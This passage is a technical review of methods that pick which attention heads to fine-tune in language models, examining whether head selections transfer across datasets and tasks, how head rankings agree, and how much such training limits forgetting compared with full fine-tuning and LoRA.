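| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.63 | 3.60 | 4.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.27 | 0.90 | −1.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | −1.65 | 4.14 |

On the 8B model, the reused heads' average lead over random heads comes entirely from coding, where they scored 44.57 and random heads scored 40.43. With no heads trained, the coding score was 46.11. As in the main experiments, training the selected heads mostly lowered the coding score less than training random ones.

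Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, but the difference between their two random selections of heads gives a rough idea of the noise. It is 2.68 points on mathematics with the 8B model, and 0.82, 0.21 and 1.08 points for the three-task averages on the three models. The lead is clearly larger than these differences only on the 1B model.

The mathematics test is also less independent than it looks. MathInstruct combines several existing datasets, including Camel-math, so the heads transferred to Camel-math came from a model that had probably already trained on many of the same problems.

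### An unexplained pattern in the scores

Oddly, some of the transfer scores differ from the main results by whole numbers of points. In the main experiments, full fine-tuning of the 8B model averaged 38.21 on the general benchmarks, 41.76 on mathematics and 62.34 on coding. In the transfer test, the same method scored 27.21, 28.76 and 42.34, which is lower by exactly 11, 13 and 20 points. For random heads on the same model, the differences are exactly 10, 10 and 20 points.

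On the two larger models, 22 of the 24 scores for full fine-tuning, no heads, random heads and ALPS differ from the corresponding average in the main results by a whole number of points, allowing for rounding. By chance, about one score in a hundred should do so. On the 1B model, only the three ALPS scores fit this pattern. No score for LoRA or for random heads spread evenly over layers fits it on any model.

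Separate training runs on different data should not produce such differences, and Chen and colleagues do not comment on them. The explanation may be innocent, such as a mistake in preparing the table. Scores on the individual benchmarks would help identify the cause, but the paper gives those only for the main experiments. Until someone explains the pattern, the 3B and 8B results should not count as separate evidence that heads transfer.

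### Two missing controls

Even with reliable scores, the experiment would leave out two comparisons. One is to choose heads afresh on the new dataset, for instance by running the whole of ALPS on Alpaca. This would show how much performance a developer gives up by reusing old heads. The share of the benefit that survives reuse is

$$\frac{\text{reused} - \text{random}}{\text{fresh} - \text{random}}$$

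where each term is the score after training that set of heads. If random heads scored 40, fresh heads 44 and reused heads 43, reuse would keep three quarters of the benefit. Chen and colleagues measured the numerator but not the denominator.

If reused heads matched fresh ones and both clearly beat random heads, developers could select heads once per task without losing performance. If fresh heads did no better than random, selection would have no benefit that could transfer, and a good score for reused heads would be weak evidence about the ranking. Reused heads could even beat fresh ones, because UltraChat has almost four times as many examples as Alpaca and might produce a better ranking.

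The other missing comparison is training on one task with heads chosen for another, such as training on CodeAlpaca with the heads chosen for mathematics. If the mathematics heads did as well as the coding heads, ALPS would be finding heads that are good to train for almost any task. One selection could then serve every task, but this would contradict the description of the heads as task-specific. If the mathematics heads did no better than randomly chosen ones, the benefit of the coding heads would be specific to coding. A result in between would suggest a mixture of general and specialised heads.

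The existing results cannot distinguish these cases. A general explanation is plausible if the PAD score mainly reflects the size of the base model's weights.

### When reuse would save time

Chen and colleagues describe choosing heads only once as a key strength of ALPS that reduces training compute "for all downstream tasks". Their timings imply that the reduction depends on the size of the later datasets. For two datasets of equal size, full fine-tuning of the 8B model would take 15.3 hours in total, compared with 12.0 hours for fine-tuning once to choose heads and then training those heads on both datasets.

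The datasets in the transfer test have 122,000 examples in total, compared with 572,000 in the original ones. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, full fine-tuning on an old dataset and its new counterpart would take about 9.3 hours on average, and ALPS about 10.3, so reusing the heads once at this scale would not save enough time to offset the time spent selecting them.

Reuse matters less for P2D and gradient-norm ranking, because a developer using either could choose new heads for each dataset at little cost.

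### Swapping heads between tasks in LoFiT

Yin and colleagues ran the cross-task control that the ALPS test lacks. Besides TruthfulQA, they used MQuAKE, which asks questions that depend on a changed fact, and CLUTRR, which asks how two people in a short story are related. They used LoFiT to choose 3% of the heads for each task, then trained offsets for each task on its own heads, on the heads chosen for each of the other tasks, and on random heads.

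| Model | Task trained | TruthfulQA heads | MQuAKE heads | CLUTRR heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | TruthfulQA | 60.5 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemma-7B | MQuAKE | 67.3 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 65.2 |
| Gemma-7B | CLUTRR | 84.9 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| Llama 2-7B | TruthfulQA | 58.1 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama 2-7B | MQuAKE | 72.7 | 73.4 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| Llama 2-7B | CLUTRR | 85.1 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.0 |
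| Llama 2-13B | TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 54.3 |
| Llama 2-13B | MQuAKE | 73.4 | 76.2 | 71.4 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | CLUTRR | 90.4 | 89.6 | 89.7 | 90.7 |

On TruthfulQA, heads chosen on another task scored 5.3 to 12.3 points below heads chosen on TruthfulQA itself, and all six differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. The heads from the other task did about as well as random heads on Gemma-7B and Llama 2-7B, and 3 to 5 points worse than random heads on Llama 2-13B.

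On MQuAKE, heads chosen on the other two tasks kept a little over half of the benefit over random heads. Averaged over the three models, MQuAKE's own heads scored 73.0, heads from the other two tasks 70.8 and random heads 68.1. On Llama 2-7B, the CLUTRR heads did slightly worse than random ones, but on the other two models all the heads from other tasks did better than random. Three of the six differences between heads from other tasks and MQuAKE's own were significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level.

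CLUTRR is a weak test of transfer because selecting heads barely helped there. Heads selected on CLUTRR averaged 88.7, and random heads averaged 88.2. Yin and colleagues suggest that the task is easy enough for a model to learn without carefully chosen heads. Still, on Llama 2-7B, heads selected on TruthfulQA scored 4.5 points below those selected on CLUTRR.

These results are evidence against a single set of heads being best for every task. Yin and colleagues found that training heads chosen on TruthfulQA raised Llama 2-7B's score on MQuAKE from 18.9 to 72.7, but training random heads raised it to 71.9. Without the random control, the heads chosen on TruthfulQA would have looked very successful.

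The size of the TruthfulQA effect may partly reflect the training method. Yin and colleagues used preference training for TruthfulQA, which raises the probability of a true answer relative to a false one, and ordinary supervised training for the other tasks. LoFiT also trains only one offset vector for each of 16 to 48 heads, so training can do little to make up for a bad choice of heads. ALPS trains all the query, key and value weights of 10% of the heads, which might make the choice matter less, so the LoFiT results can't be assumed to hold for ALPS.

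### Shared components do not guarantee transfer

An experiment with full fine-tuning gives a reason for caution about predicting whether heads will transfer by checking whether two tasks depend on the same parts of the model. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small and medium-sized models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets per task. They estimated which connections between heads and MLP layers mattered most to each task, using gradients to predict the effect of corrupting the input.

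Tasks of different kinds shared important components, but fine-tuning on one task did not improve performance on the other. In some cases with high overlap, performance on the other task got worse. This is indirect evidence about reusing heads, because all weights were trainable and the model was tested on the second task without being trained on it, whereas someone reusing heads would train them on the new task. The result does show that two tasks can use the same component and need different changes to it.

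### PASTA: one head profile for several tasks

More encouraging evidence for reuse across tasks comes from a method that changes how heads behave without training them. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach), which lets a user mark part of a prompt for emphasis. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention on every unmarked token by a small number $\alpha$ and rescales the weights to add up to one:

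$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if token } j \text{ is marked} \\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $C_i$ is the total before rescaling. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01. If a head gives 20% of its attention to the marked text, steering raises this to $0.2/(0.2 + 0.01 \times 0.8)$, or 96%.

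To choose the heads, they steered one head at a time and measured the model's performance on 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks. They kept the heads that ranked near the top on every task. With cutoffs ranging from the top 300 to the top 500 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads, they kept between 25 and 86.

The four tasks were writing an answer in JSON (a structured data format), replacing "he" and "she" with "they", identifying a person's occupation from a biography, and using a new fact that contradicts an old one. To test reuse on one task, Zhang and colleagues chose heads using only the other three.

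| Heads steered | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 45.0 |
| Chosen on the other three tasks | 85.9 | 77.8 |
| Chosen on all four tasks | 95.5 | 85.2 |
| Chosen on the tested task alone | 96.6 | 93.3 |

Heads chosen without using the tested task gave about two thirds of the improvement that task-specific heads gave. They did much worse on JSON, where GPT-J produced valid output in 46.7% of cases with heads chosen on the other tasks, compared with 85.7% with heads chosen for JSON. With LLaMA-7B, heads chosen on the other tasks raised the share of valid JSON from 60.0% to 88.2% but lowered the share with the correct occupation from 54.9% to 49.1%.

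Three of the four tasks use the same collection of biographies, so the tasks are less varied than they may appear. The new-fact task uses different text, however, and transfer worked best there. LLaMA-7B preferred the new fact in 98.8% of cases with heads chosen on the other tasks, 99.2% with heads chosen for the new-fact task, and 58.5% without steering.

PASTA shows that the same intervention on a single set of heads can help on several tasks. It can't show that these heads are good ones to train, because the intervention always concentrates attention on text that a user has marked. In training, the changes have to be learned, and different tasks may require different ones. Zhang and colleagues compared steering their selected heads with steering all heads, whole layers and single heads, but not with steering random sets of the same size. Steering all heads made LLaMA-7B worse at JSON than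 no steering, so some selection was necessary, but the comparison does not show how precise the selection had to be.

The profiling method could still be useful for training. A developer could rank heads on several tasks, keep those that score highly on all of them, and train only these on a new task. Comparing the results with those from training random heads and heads chosen for the new task would test whether a reusable set exists. Such a set might be small, since in the head-reweighting experiments by Oikarinen and colleagues, most heads that changed did so on only one dataset.

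### Later versions of a model

Chen and colleagues write that the heads remain transferable "across subsequent fine-tuning cycles". Their experiment changed the dataset but kept the same three base models, so it does not show whether a selection still works after the model itself is updated.

Reuse is most plausible when the new version starts from the old version's weights, since each head then begins with the function it had before. If a developer trains the new version from scratch, there is no reason to expect head 12 in layer 10 to do the same job in both models, even if their architectures are identical, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Reuse may be impossible if the architecture changes, as it did between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

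A simple test would be to choose heads in a base model and train them in its instruction-tuned version, with freshly chosen heads and random heads as controls. No such test seems to have appeared by December 2026, nor does any replication of the ALPS transfer experiment. Shi and colleagues train the heads used for one task on a second task, but they do this to measure how much of the first task the model forgets.

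## How far head rankings agree across samples, datasets and tasks

Besides training reused heads, researchers can rank the heads twice on different data and compare the rankings, as they did years before ALPS. The two rankings agree only slightly more than chance in some results and are nearly identical in others. Agreement depends largely on the score used to rank the heads, which part of the rankings researchers compare, and whether the model also changes between the two rankings.

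### Removal studies of 2019 and 2020

Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from a model that translates English into French. Its encoder, the part that reads the English text, has 96 self-attention heads. Only eight of them significantly changed translation quality when removed, and four of those eight removals improved it.

Michel and colleagues then repeated the removals on a second dataset of noisier text, and also compared two datasets for BERT on the task of judging how two sentences are logically related. In both models, the effects of removing each head on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the effects on one dataset would account for only a quarter of the variation in the effects on the other. The real agreement is probably closer, because most of the effects were too small to distinguish from noise, which lowers the correlation. Both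 datasets in each pair test the same task, so these comparisons don't test whether the most important heads, which the paper calls "universally" important, also matter for other tasks.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, gave each encoder head of a translation model a gate and penalised open gates while they continued to train the encoder. On a standard English–Russian dataset, the model kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads and lost 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, it kept four heads and lost 0.25 points. The remaining heads could adapt during training, so the removed heads may still have been useful in the original model.

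Voita and colleagues also found heads with similar roles in separately trained models for three language pairs and two kinds of text. Some heads attended to the neighbouring word, others linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. The similarity is in what the heads do, so it doesn't provide a list of head numbers to reuse.

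*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports much weaker agreement. The researchers fine-tuned BERT five times on the same task with different random seeds, pruned each model, and compared which heads survived. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.15 and 0.32. If half of the heads survive in each run, these values mean that two runs agree on about 58% to 66% of heads, compared with 50% by chance.

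Agreement was low in the BERT experiment partly because it changed the model and kept the data fixed, whereas Michel and colleagues changed only the data. In addition, at any stage of pruning, most heads had similarly low importance scores and could be removed with about equal success, so small differences between runs can decide which heads are kept.

### Small sets of heads that a capability depends on

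Bair and colleagues used regression to estimate each head's effect in their removal experiments, and concentrated on the few heads with the largest effects. Across six Llama and Qwen models, removing the five highest-ranked heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 23 to 60 points and on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, by 7 to 49 points. Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 36% to 0% on MBPP. The average loss on general benchmarks was always below four points.

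Bair and colleagues checked whether the heads matter beyond one dataset by removing heads found on GSM8K, a set of word problems, and testing the model on Arithmetic, a set of bare calculations.

| Model | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on Arithmetic | Heads shared by the two top-five lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 60.2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 | 53.6 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 2.0 | 0 |

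The result also holds in the other direction for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the heads found on Arithmetic lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points, almost as much as removing the heads found on GSM8K. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points and had almost no effect on Arithmetic. Removing heads found on MBPP lowered accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, by 15.9 points, compared with 2.7 points for random heads.

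Two lists of five heads drawn at random from the model's 1,024 would have two or more heads in common about once in 5,000 tries, so the overlap between the mathematics lists is not due to chance. Bair and colleagues conclude that the heads generalise across datasets that test the same capability, but on the 1B model, word problems and calculations seem to depend on different heads.

Head rankings can also agree across datasets because the datasets share a format. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing one head in the first layer lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 60.4% to 23.7%, about what guessing would give. It had a similar effect on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but lowered accuracy on GSM8K, which is not multiple-choice, by only 1.3 points. Bair and colleagues suggest that this head handles the question format, though someone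 comparing only the multiple-choice tests might think it stores scientific knowledge.

Agreement falls quickly further down the ranking. Bair and colleagues compared the regression with removing every head of Llama-3.1-8B individually, both on GSM8K. With 300 evaluations, the regression found 67% of the top two heads identified by individual removal, 53% of the top five and 27% of the top ten. For coding, swearing and rhyming, the top-five lists from the four search methods they tried had only one head in common. ALPS trains 103 heads in this model, so most of the heads it selects rank far below the point where removal rankings stop agreeing.

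### Resampling one dataset

The score used by ALPS and P2D appears much more stable. P2D ranks heads using a brief fine-tuning run on 100 random examples, so another random seed could select different heads. Chen and colleagues repeated the selection with several seeds for a model with 784 heads. On average, the lists of the top 79 heads overlapped by 90.7%, or about 72 heads. Two random lists of that length would share about eight heads, or 10%.

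This test resamples a single dataset. It shows that a small sample is enough to reproduce the selection, so P2D doesn't need a longer run to choose heads. It can't show that a different dataset would give the same heads, or that the selection depends on the task. For example, a score that measured only the size of each head's original weights would give 100% overlap on any data.

The test is also easier to pass than it looks, because heads that share keys and values tend to get similar scores. If the selected heads filled whole groups of seven, selecting them would amount to choosing about 11 groups out of 112.

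### Rankings by gradient norm

Shi and colleagues compared rankings both within and between tasks. They report a Spearman distance, which is one minus the Spearman correlation between two rankings. For $n$ heads without ties, it can be calculated from the number of places $d_h$ that each head moves:

$$D = \frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five heads rank A, B, C, D, E on one dataset and B, A, C, D, E on another. Two heads move one place each, so the distance is $6 \times 2/(5 \times 24) = 0.1$. Identical rankings have a distance of 0, unrelated rankings average 1, and a complete reversal gives 2.

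| Rankings compared | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of mathematics problems | 0.025 | 0.067 |
| Samples of instructions | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| Samples of coding problems | 0.051 | 0.047 |
| Mathematics and instructions | 0.044 | 0.076 |
| Mathematics and coding | 0.084 | 0.121 |
| Instructions and coding | 0.081 | 0.104 |

Head rankings differ more between any two tasks than within either one, but the gap between tasks is small. On Qwen3-1.7B, the rankings from two samples of coding problems were less similar than the rankings for mathematics and instruction following were to each other. The coding samples had only 487 problems each, compared with 1,000 for the other tasks, so their rankings were probably noisier.

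All the distances are small. In a list of 288 groups of heads, as in Qwen3-4B, a distance of 0.121 means that a group typically moves about 41 places (root mean square). Even between two samples of mathematics problems, a group typically moves about 30 places.

Some of the difference between tasks is therefore sampling noise. A standard correction divides the correlation between two tasks by the geometric mean of the correlations within each task. For mathematics and coding on Qwen3-4B, this gives

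$$\frac{0.879}{\sqrt{0.933 \times 0.953}} \approx 0.93$$

The corrected correlations range from about 0.93 to 0.98 across all pairs of tasks. These estimates are rough because the coding samples were only half the size of the coding training set. Even so, mathematics, coding and instruction following clearly produce nearly the same ranking of heads.

The top half of the ranking also changes little during training. The lowest overlap with the original top half was 72.3%, for Qwen3-1.7B after 400 steps of instruction training, but by 600 steps it had risen to 91.1%. Part of the dip was probably measurement noise, because a steady drift away from the original ranking would not reverse.

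Heads can differ in importance long before fine-tuning. Michel and colleagues trained a small translation model from scratch and measured the effect of pruning after each pass through the data. In the first two passes, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that the heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads, starting with the least important, and the model kept 85% to 90% of its score.

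### What nearly identical rankings could mean

Shi and colleagues interpret the small distances between tasks as a "shared intrinsic hierarchy". If this is right, the ranking depends mostly on the model rather than the task. One selection could then serve many tasks, and transfer between datasets would be easy. But calling the selected heads task-sensitive would be misleading, since they would have ranked highly on almost any task.

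This is hard to reconcile with evidence that the right heads depend on the task. With LoFiT, heads chosen on other tasks did no better than random ones on TruthfulQA, and Bair and colleagues found different heads for mathematics and code. Part of the conflict may arise because Bair and colleagues removed universal heads before comparing tasks, which makes the remaining lists look more distinct, whereas Shi and colleagues kept every head in the ranking.

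Differences between layers could also produce much of the agreement. Suppose the ranges of gradient sizes in Qwen3-4B's 36 layers did not overlap, and the layers ranked in the same order for every task. Even if the eight groups within each layer were in random order every time, the distance between two rankings would be only about 0.0008. Real layers overlap, so the effect must be weaker, but a small distance does not show that the same heads stand out within each layer. Calculating the distance separately for each layer would test whether they do. This matters because, in the instruction-following experiments, choosing layers contributed more to the gain than choosing heads within them.

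A gradient norm also leaves out the direction in which the weights need to move, so you can't tell from it whether a model would do better without a particular head. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for heads whose removal improves a model. They chose up to three heads using one set of examples, then removed them and tested the model on other examples. Scores rose in all 12 combinations of three models and four tasks, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. The largest gain was on Arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%.

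To explain such results, Nguyen and colleagues analyse a small attention model trained on two tasks that conflict. Task A requires the model to ignore a certain input, while task B requires it to multiply that input by a number, say 2. If the model uses a multiplier $w$ for both, and the input is always 1 or −1, the errors due to this input are

$$L_A = w^2, \qquad L_B = (2-w)^2$$

Training on both tasks equally gives $w = 1$, with an error of 1 on each task. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training concentrates the conflicting input in particular heads. Removing such a head sets $w$ to 0, which lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4.

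At $w = 1$, the slope of the error is 2 for task A and −2 for task B. Gradient-norm ranking would give this head the same score on both tasks, even though a smaller multiplier reduces the error on task A and a larger one reduces it on task B. At any optimum of the sum of two losses, their gradients cancel for every weight, so every head has the same gradient norm on both tasks. Large language models train on far more than two tasks and do not reach an exact optimum, but the example shows that two tasks can have identical head rankings and require opposite changes.

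Identical rankings would not rule out reuse, because training can change the same heads differently for each task. But they would make it doubtful that the score measures anything specific to the task. Calculating the gradients with random rewards would be a useful control. If the ranking stayed nearly the same, it could not depend much on what the task rewards.

### The top tenth can differ when the full rankings agree

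Chen and colleagues interpret their results in almost the opposite way from Shi and colleagues. For both ALPS and P2D, they show heatmaps of the heads' scores and take the different patterns as evidence that each task has its own sensitive heads. In P2D, this is part of their Strong Map Hypothesis, which holds that a small set of heads dominates adaptation to a task and responds to particular patterns in its data.

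The two interpretations can both be right, because a correlation over the full ranking says little about the top 10%. Take 100 heads, and suppose that a second task swaps the heads in places 1 to 10 with those in places 11 to 20. Twenty heads move ten places each and the other 80 stay where they are. The distance is

$$\frac{6 \times 20 \times 10^2}{100 \times (100^2-1)} \approx 0.012$$

This distance is less than half the smallest that Shi and colleagues measured between two samples of the same task, yet the two top-10 lists share no heads.

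Such a neat swap is unlikely in practice. If the scores from each pair of rankings were jointly normal, the distances between rankings would imply that two tasks share 67% to 80% of their top tenth of heads, and that two samples of one task share 76% to 85%. A fifth to a third of the selected heads would then differ between tasks, but sampling noise alone would produce most of those differences.

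These estimates are for gradient norms and may not apply to PAD scores, which come from weight changes in other models. For P2D, a direct count of how many of the top 79 heads two tasks share, such as GSM8K and DialogSum, would be more informative, but that figure is missing. It could be compared with the 90.7% overlap between seeds. An overlap near 90% between tasks would mean that the selection is almost independent of the task, while an overlap near 10% would support the idea that each task has its own heads.

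Heatmaps are a poor substitute for this count. The brightest cells stand out, so two maps can look different even if most of the selected heads are the same. Telling whether a difference comes from the task also requires a second map for the same task, made from different data. In ALPS, the task-tuned models also had different amounts of training data, which could affect the maps.

*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) offers a better way to make such comparisons. The researchers studied heads that matter when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, and compared the top ten in base models with the top ten in their instruction-tuned versions. They defined overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. One Llama comparison gave an overlap of 0.82, equivalent to two lists of ten sharing nine heads. The lowest overlap for Qwen was 0.54, equivalent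 to sharing seven. Both were far above chance. The researchers report correlations for the full rankings separately.

This is also some evidence that the same heads could still be selected after a model update, at least when the update is instruction tuning. The comparison does not test whether they would still be good heads to train.

### Agreement between layers and between individual weights

Researchers have made similar comparisons for units larger and smaller than heads. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates each layer's contribution to performance with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide credit among members of a team. A few "cornerstone" layers were important across various tasks, although their contribution depended on the model. Similarly, all the universal heads that Bair and colleagues list are in the first two layers.

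*Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026) scored layers while fine-tuning models to revise text. The important layers were consistent across datasets, for example layers 5 to 31 in Qwen2.5-14B. But that is 27 of the model's 48 layers, and two random sets of 27 would share more than half their layers on average. When the models had to predict the intention behind a revision, the important layers were not consistent across datasets. The paper suggests this is because language models mostly learn to generate text rather than classify it.

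Agreement is much lower for individual weights. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) compares "circuits" that each contain 5% of a model's weights, extracted using different datasets. Any two circuits shared 13% to 18% of their weights, compared with 5% expected by chance. Datasets that looked closely related sometimes had clearly different circuits.

Rankings of larger units may agree more only because each unit's score combines many weights. The query matrix of a single head in Qwen3-4B has about 330,000 weights, so much of the variation in individual gradients averages out when they are combined into one norm. A head can therefore have the same rank on two datasets even if training on each would change different weights inside it. This does not necessarily prevent reuse of the ranking, since a method that trains whole heads can still update every weight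 in them.

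## Forgetting after one round of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new training data does not exercise. Chen and colleagues claim that training only selected heads limits this damage, and they tested this once with ALPS and once with P2D. In both tests, training only selected heads preserved more general knowledge than full fine-tuning or LoRA. Only the ALPS test included a comparison with randomly chosen heads, and neither test compared the methods when they had learned the new task equally well.

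### The ALPS test

For ALPS, Chen and colleagues tested the fine-tuned Llama models on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They do not say which of their three training datasets they used to fine-tune these models. The table gives the average of the two scores.

| Attention weights trained | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before fine-tuning | 32.50 | 63.55 | 73.20 |
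| All (full fine-tuning) | 27.55 | 47.52 | 57.87 |
| None | 25.49 | 46.56 | 35.98 |
| Random 10% of heads | 27.07 | 46.43 | 58.76 |
| Random 10%, spread evenly over layers | 26.96 | 46.66 | 57.86 |
| LoRA | 28.39 | 49.08 | 59.65 |
| 10% with the highest PAD scores | 29.31 | 50.60 | 61.08 |

The 8B model lost 15.3 points after full fine-tuning and 12.1 after ALPS, so ALPS avoided about a fifth of the loss. It also avoided about a fifth on the 3B model and just over a third on the 1B model, which started only a few points above the 25% expected from guessing.

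Chen and colleagues attribute this to sparsity, arguing that a model with fewer trained heads overfits the new data less. The results for random heads are evidence against that explanation. Models trained with the same number of randomly chosen heads forgot slightly more than fully fine-tuned ones at 1B and 3B, and only 0.9 points less at 8B. ALPS beat random heads by 2.2, 4.2 and 2.3 points at the three sizes, while the two random selections differed from each other by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. The advantage of ALPS over full fine-tuning therefore seems to come mostly from which heads it trains.

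Freezing every head gave by far the worst result on the 8B model. The weights outside the mask, probably including the MLP layers, still changed, so training fewer heads does not by itself protect a model. The model scored 22.95 on MMLU, slightly worse than guessing, but 49.01 on ARC-Challenge. Because it still answered about half of the ARC-Challenge science questions correctly, it probably had not lost everything that MMLU tests. It may instead have stopped giving its answers in the format the scoring program expects.

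### Where the original scores come from

The forgetting in this test may be smaller than it looks. The original models' scores are identical to those Meta published, which NVIDIA's *Model Information* page reproduces. Meta used its own evaluation software and put 25 solved examples in every ARC-Challenge prompt, while Chen and colleagues used different software and no examples. Solved examples usually raise a model's score, so part of the drop on ARC-Challenge may come from leaving them out. Both used five examples for MMLU, which makes the 8B model's fall from 66.7 to 55.4 more credible.

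The mismatch affects every method equally, so it can't change their order, but it does change the share of the loss that ALPS avoids. On ARC-Challenge, the 8B model fell from 79.7 to 60.3 with full fine-tuning and to 64.3 with ALPS, so ALPS avoided 20% of the drop. If the original model would have scored only 70 without examples, the share would be 41%. Running the original models through the same tests as the fine-tuned ones would show the actual share.

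### Scores on the other tasks

Chen and colleagues also tested some of the models on tasks they had not been trained for, such as coding after training on mathematics. They give no scores for the original models on these tests, so the results only compare the methods with each other. The table gives ALPS's average lead over full fine-tuning on the benchmarks for the two other tasks.

| Model | Trained on code | Trained on mathematics | Trained on general conversations |
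|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

ALPS did better than full fine-tuning in eight of the nine cases, most clearly after training on mathematics. Nearly half of its 3.8-point lead on the 1B model comes from GPQA, where ALPS scored 18.7 and full fine-tuning 8.3. Both scores are lower than random guessing would get, so this gap probably reflects how the models gave their answers rather than a difference in ability.

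These results also make the collapse with frozen heads harder to believe. On the 8B model, freezing all heads gave averages within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning on the other tasks. After training on general conversations, the model with frozen heads still solved 53% of GSM8K problems, which would be surprising if it had lost most of its general ability. This comparison doesn't include randomly chosen heads, so it can't show whether ALPS's lead comes from its choice of heads.

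### The P2D test

For P2D, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on a tenth of UltraChat and tested it without examples in the prompt.

| Training method | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.23 | 88.14 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.34 | 61.89 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 63.12 | 71.56 |
| Selected 10% of heads | 67.45 | 78.23 |

Training only the selected heads avoided 62% of the loss caused by full fine-tuning on both benchmarks, and LoRA avoided 37% to 38%. The benefit of training selected heads is about three times as large as in the 8B ALPS test, but this test has no comparison with randomly chosen heads. Full fine-tuning is the only one of the three methods that changes the MLP layers, which could account for much of its greater loss.

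Chen and colleagues also don't report how much each model learned from UltraChat. In their other experiments with the tenth of the data that P2D chooses, models with only selected heads trained scored 1.3 points higher on the new tasks than fully fine-tuned models. This makes it less likely that models trained this way retained more simply because they learned less, but those experiments used different datasets.

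### Why retention must be compared at equal learning

Lowering the learning rate, stopping early or freezing more weights can reduce forgetting just by reducing how much the model learns. Suppose method A gains 10 points on a new task and loses 5 on old ones, while method B gains 4 and loses 1. If training with A had stopped at a gain of 4 points, it might also have lost only 1. To compare the methods fairly, researchers can train models with each method under many settings, then compare the old-task scores of models that do equally well on the new task.

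*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes a method that penalises changes that move a LoRA model away from the original. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting, but the model learned more slowly or learned less.

The trade-off has been central to research on LoRA since *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) by Biderman, Portes and colleagues. After instruction training on code, their fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on tests of earlier abilities, and LoRA with rank 64 scored 0.509. Forgetting increased with rank. After instruction training on mathematics, LoRA with rank 256 scored 0.567, barely above the 0.559 for full fine-tuning.

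*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so learning less does not fully explain LoRA's better retention. But LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning when the learning rate was large. Each test of selected heads included only one LoRA run, which is therefore a weak basis for ranking the methods.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

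A recent method that trains few weights shows the same problem clearly. It uses a memory layer, a large table of trainable rows, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer finds the few rows whose keys match best and returns a weighted average of their values. Different inputs read different rows, so training can change some rows without changing those that other inputs need.

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. At each step they trained only the 512 highest-scoring rows out of 16,384 in each layer. One of their scores for row $i$ is

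$$s(i) = p_{\text{batch}}(i)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{batch}}(i)}{p_{\text{background}}(i)}$$

where the two probabilities are the row's share of all reads in the current batch and in general text. A row with 1% of the reads in the batch and 0.1% in general text scores 0.023. A row with 2% of the reads in both scores zero, even though the batch uses it more.

Gupta and colleagues trained on 60,000 medical exam questions. They measured forgetting with TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and with perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

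| Method | Medical exam (%) | TriviaQA (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory, TF-IDF score | 34.6 | 25.5 | 12.8 |
| Sparse memory, score above | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Sparse memory, score above, trainable strength | 37.8 | 22.3 | 13.1 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

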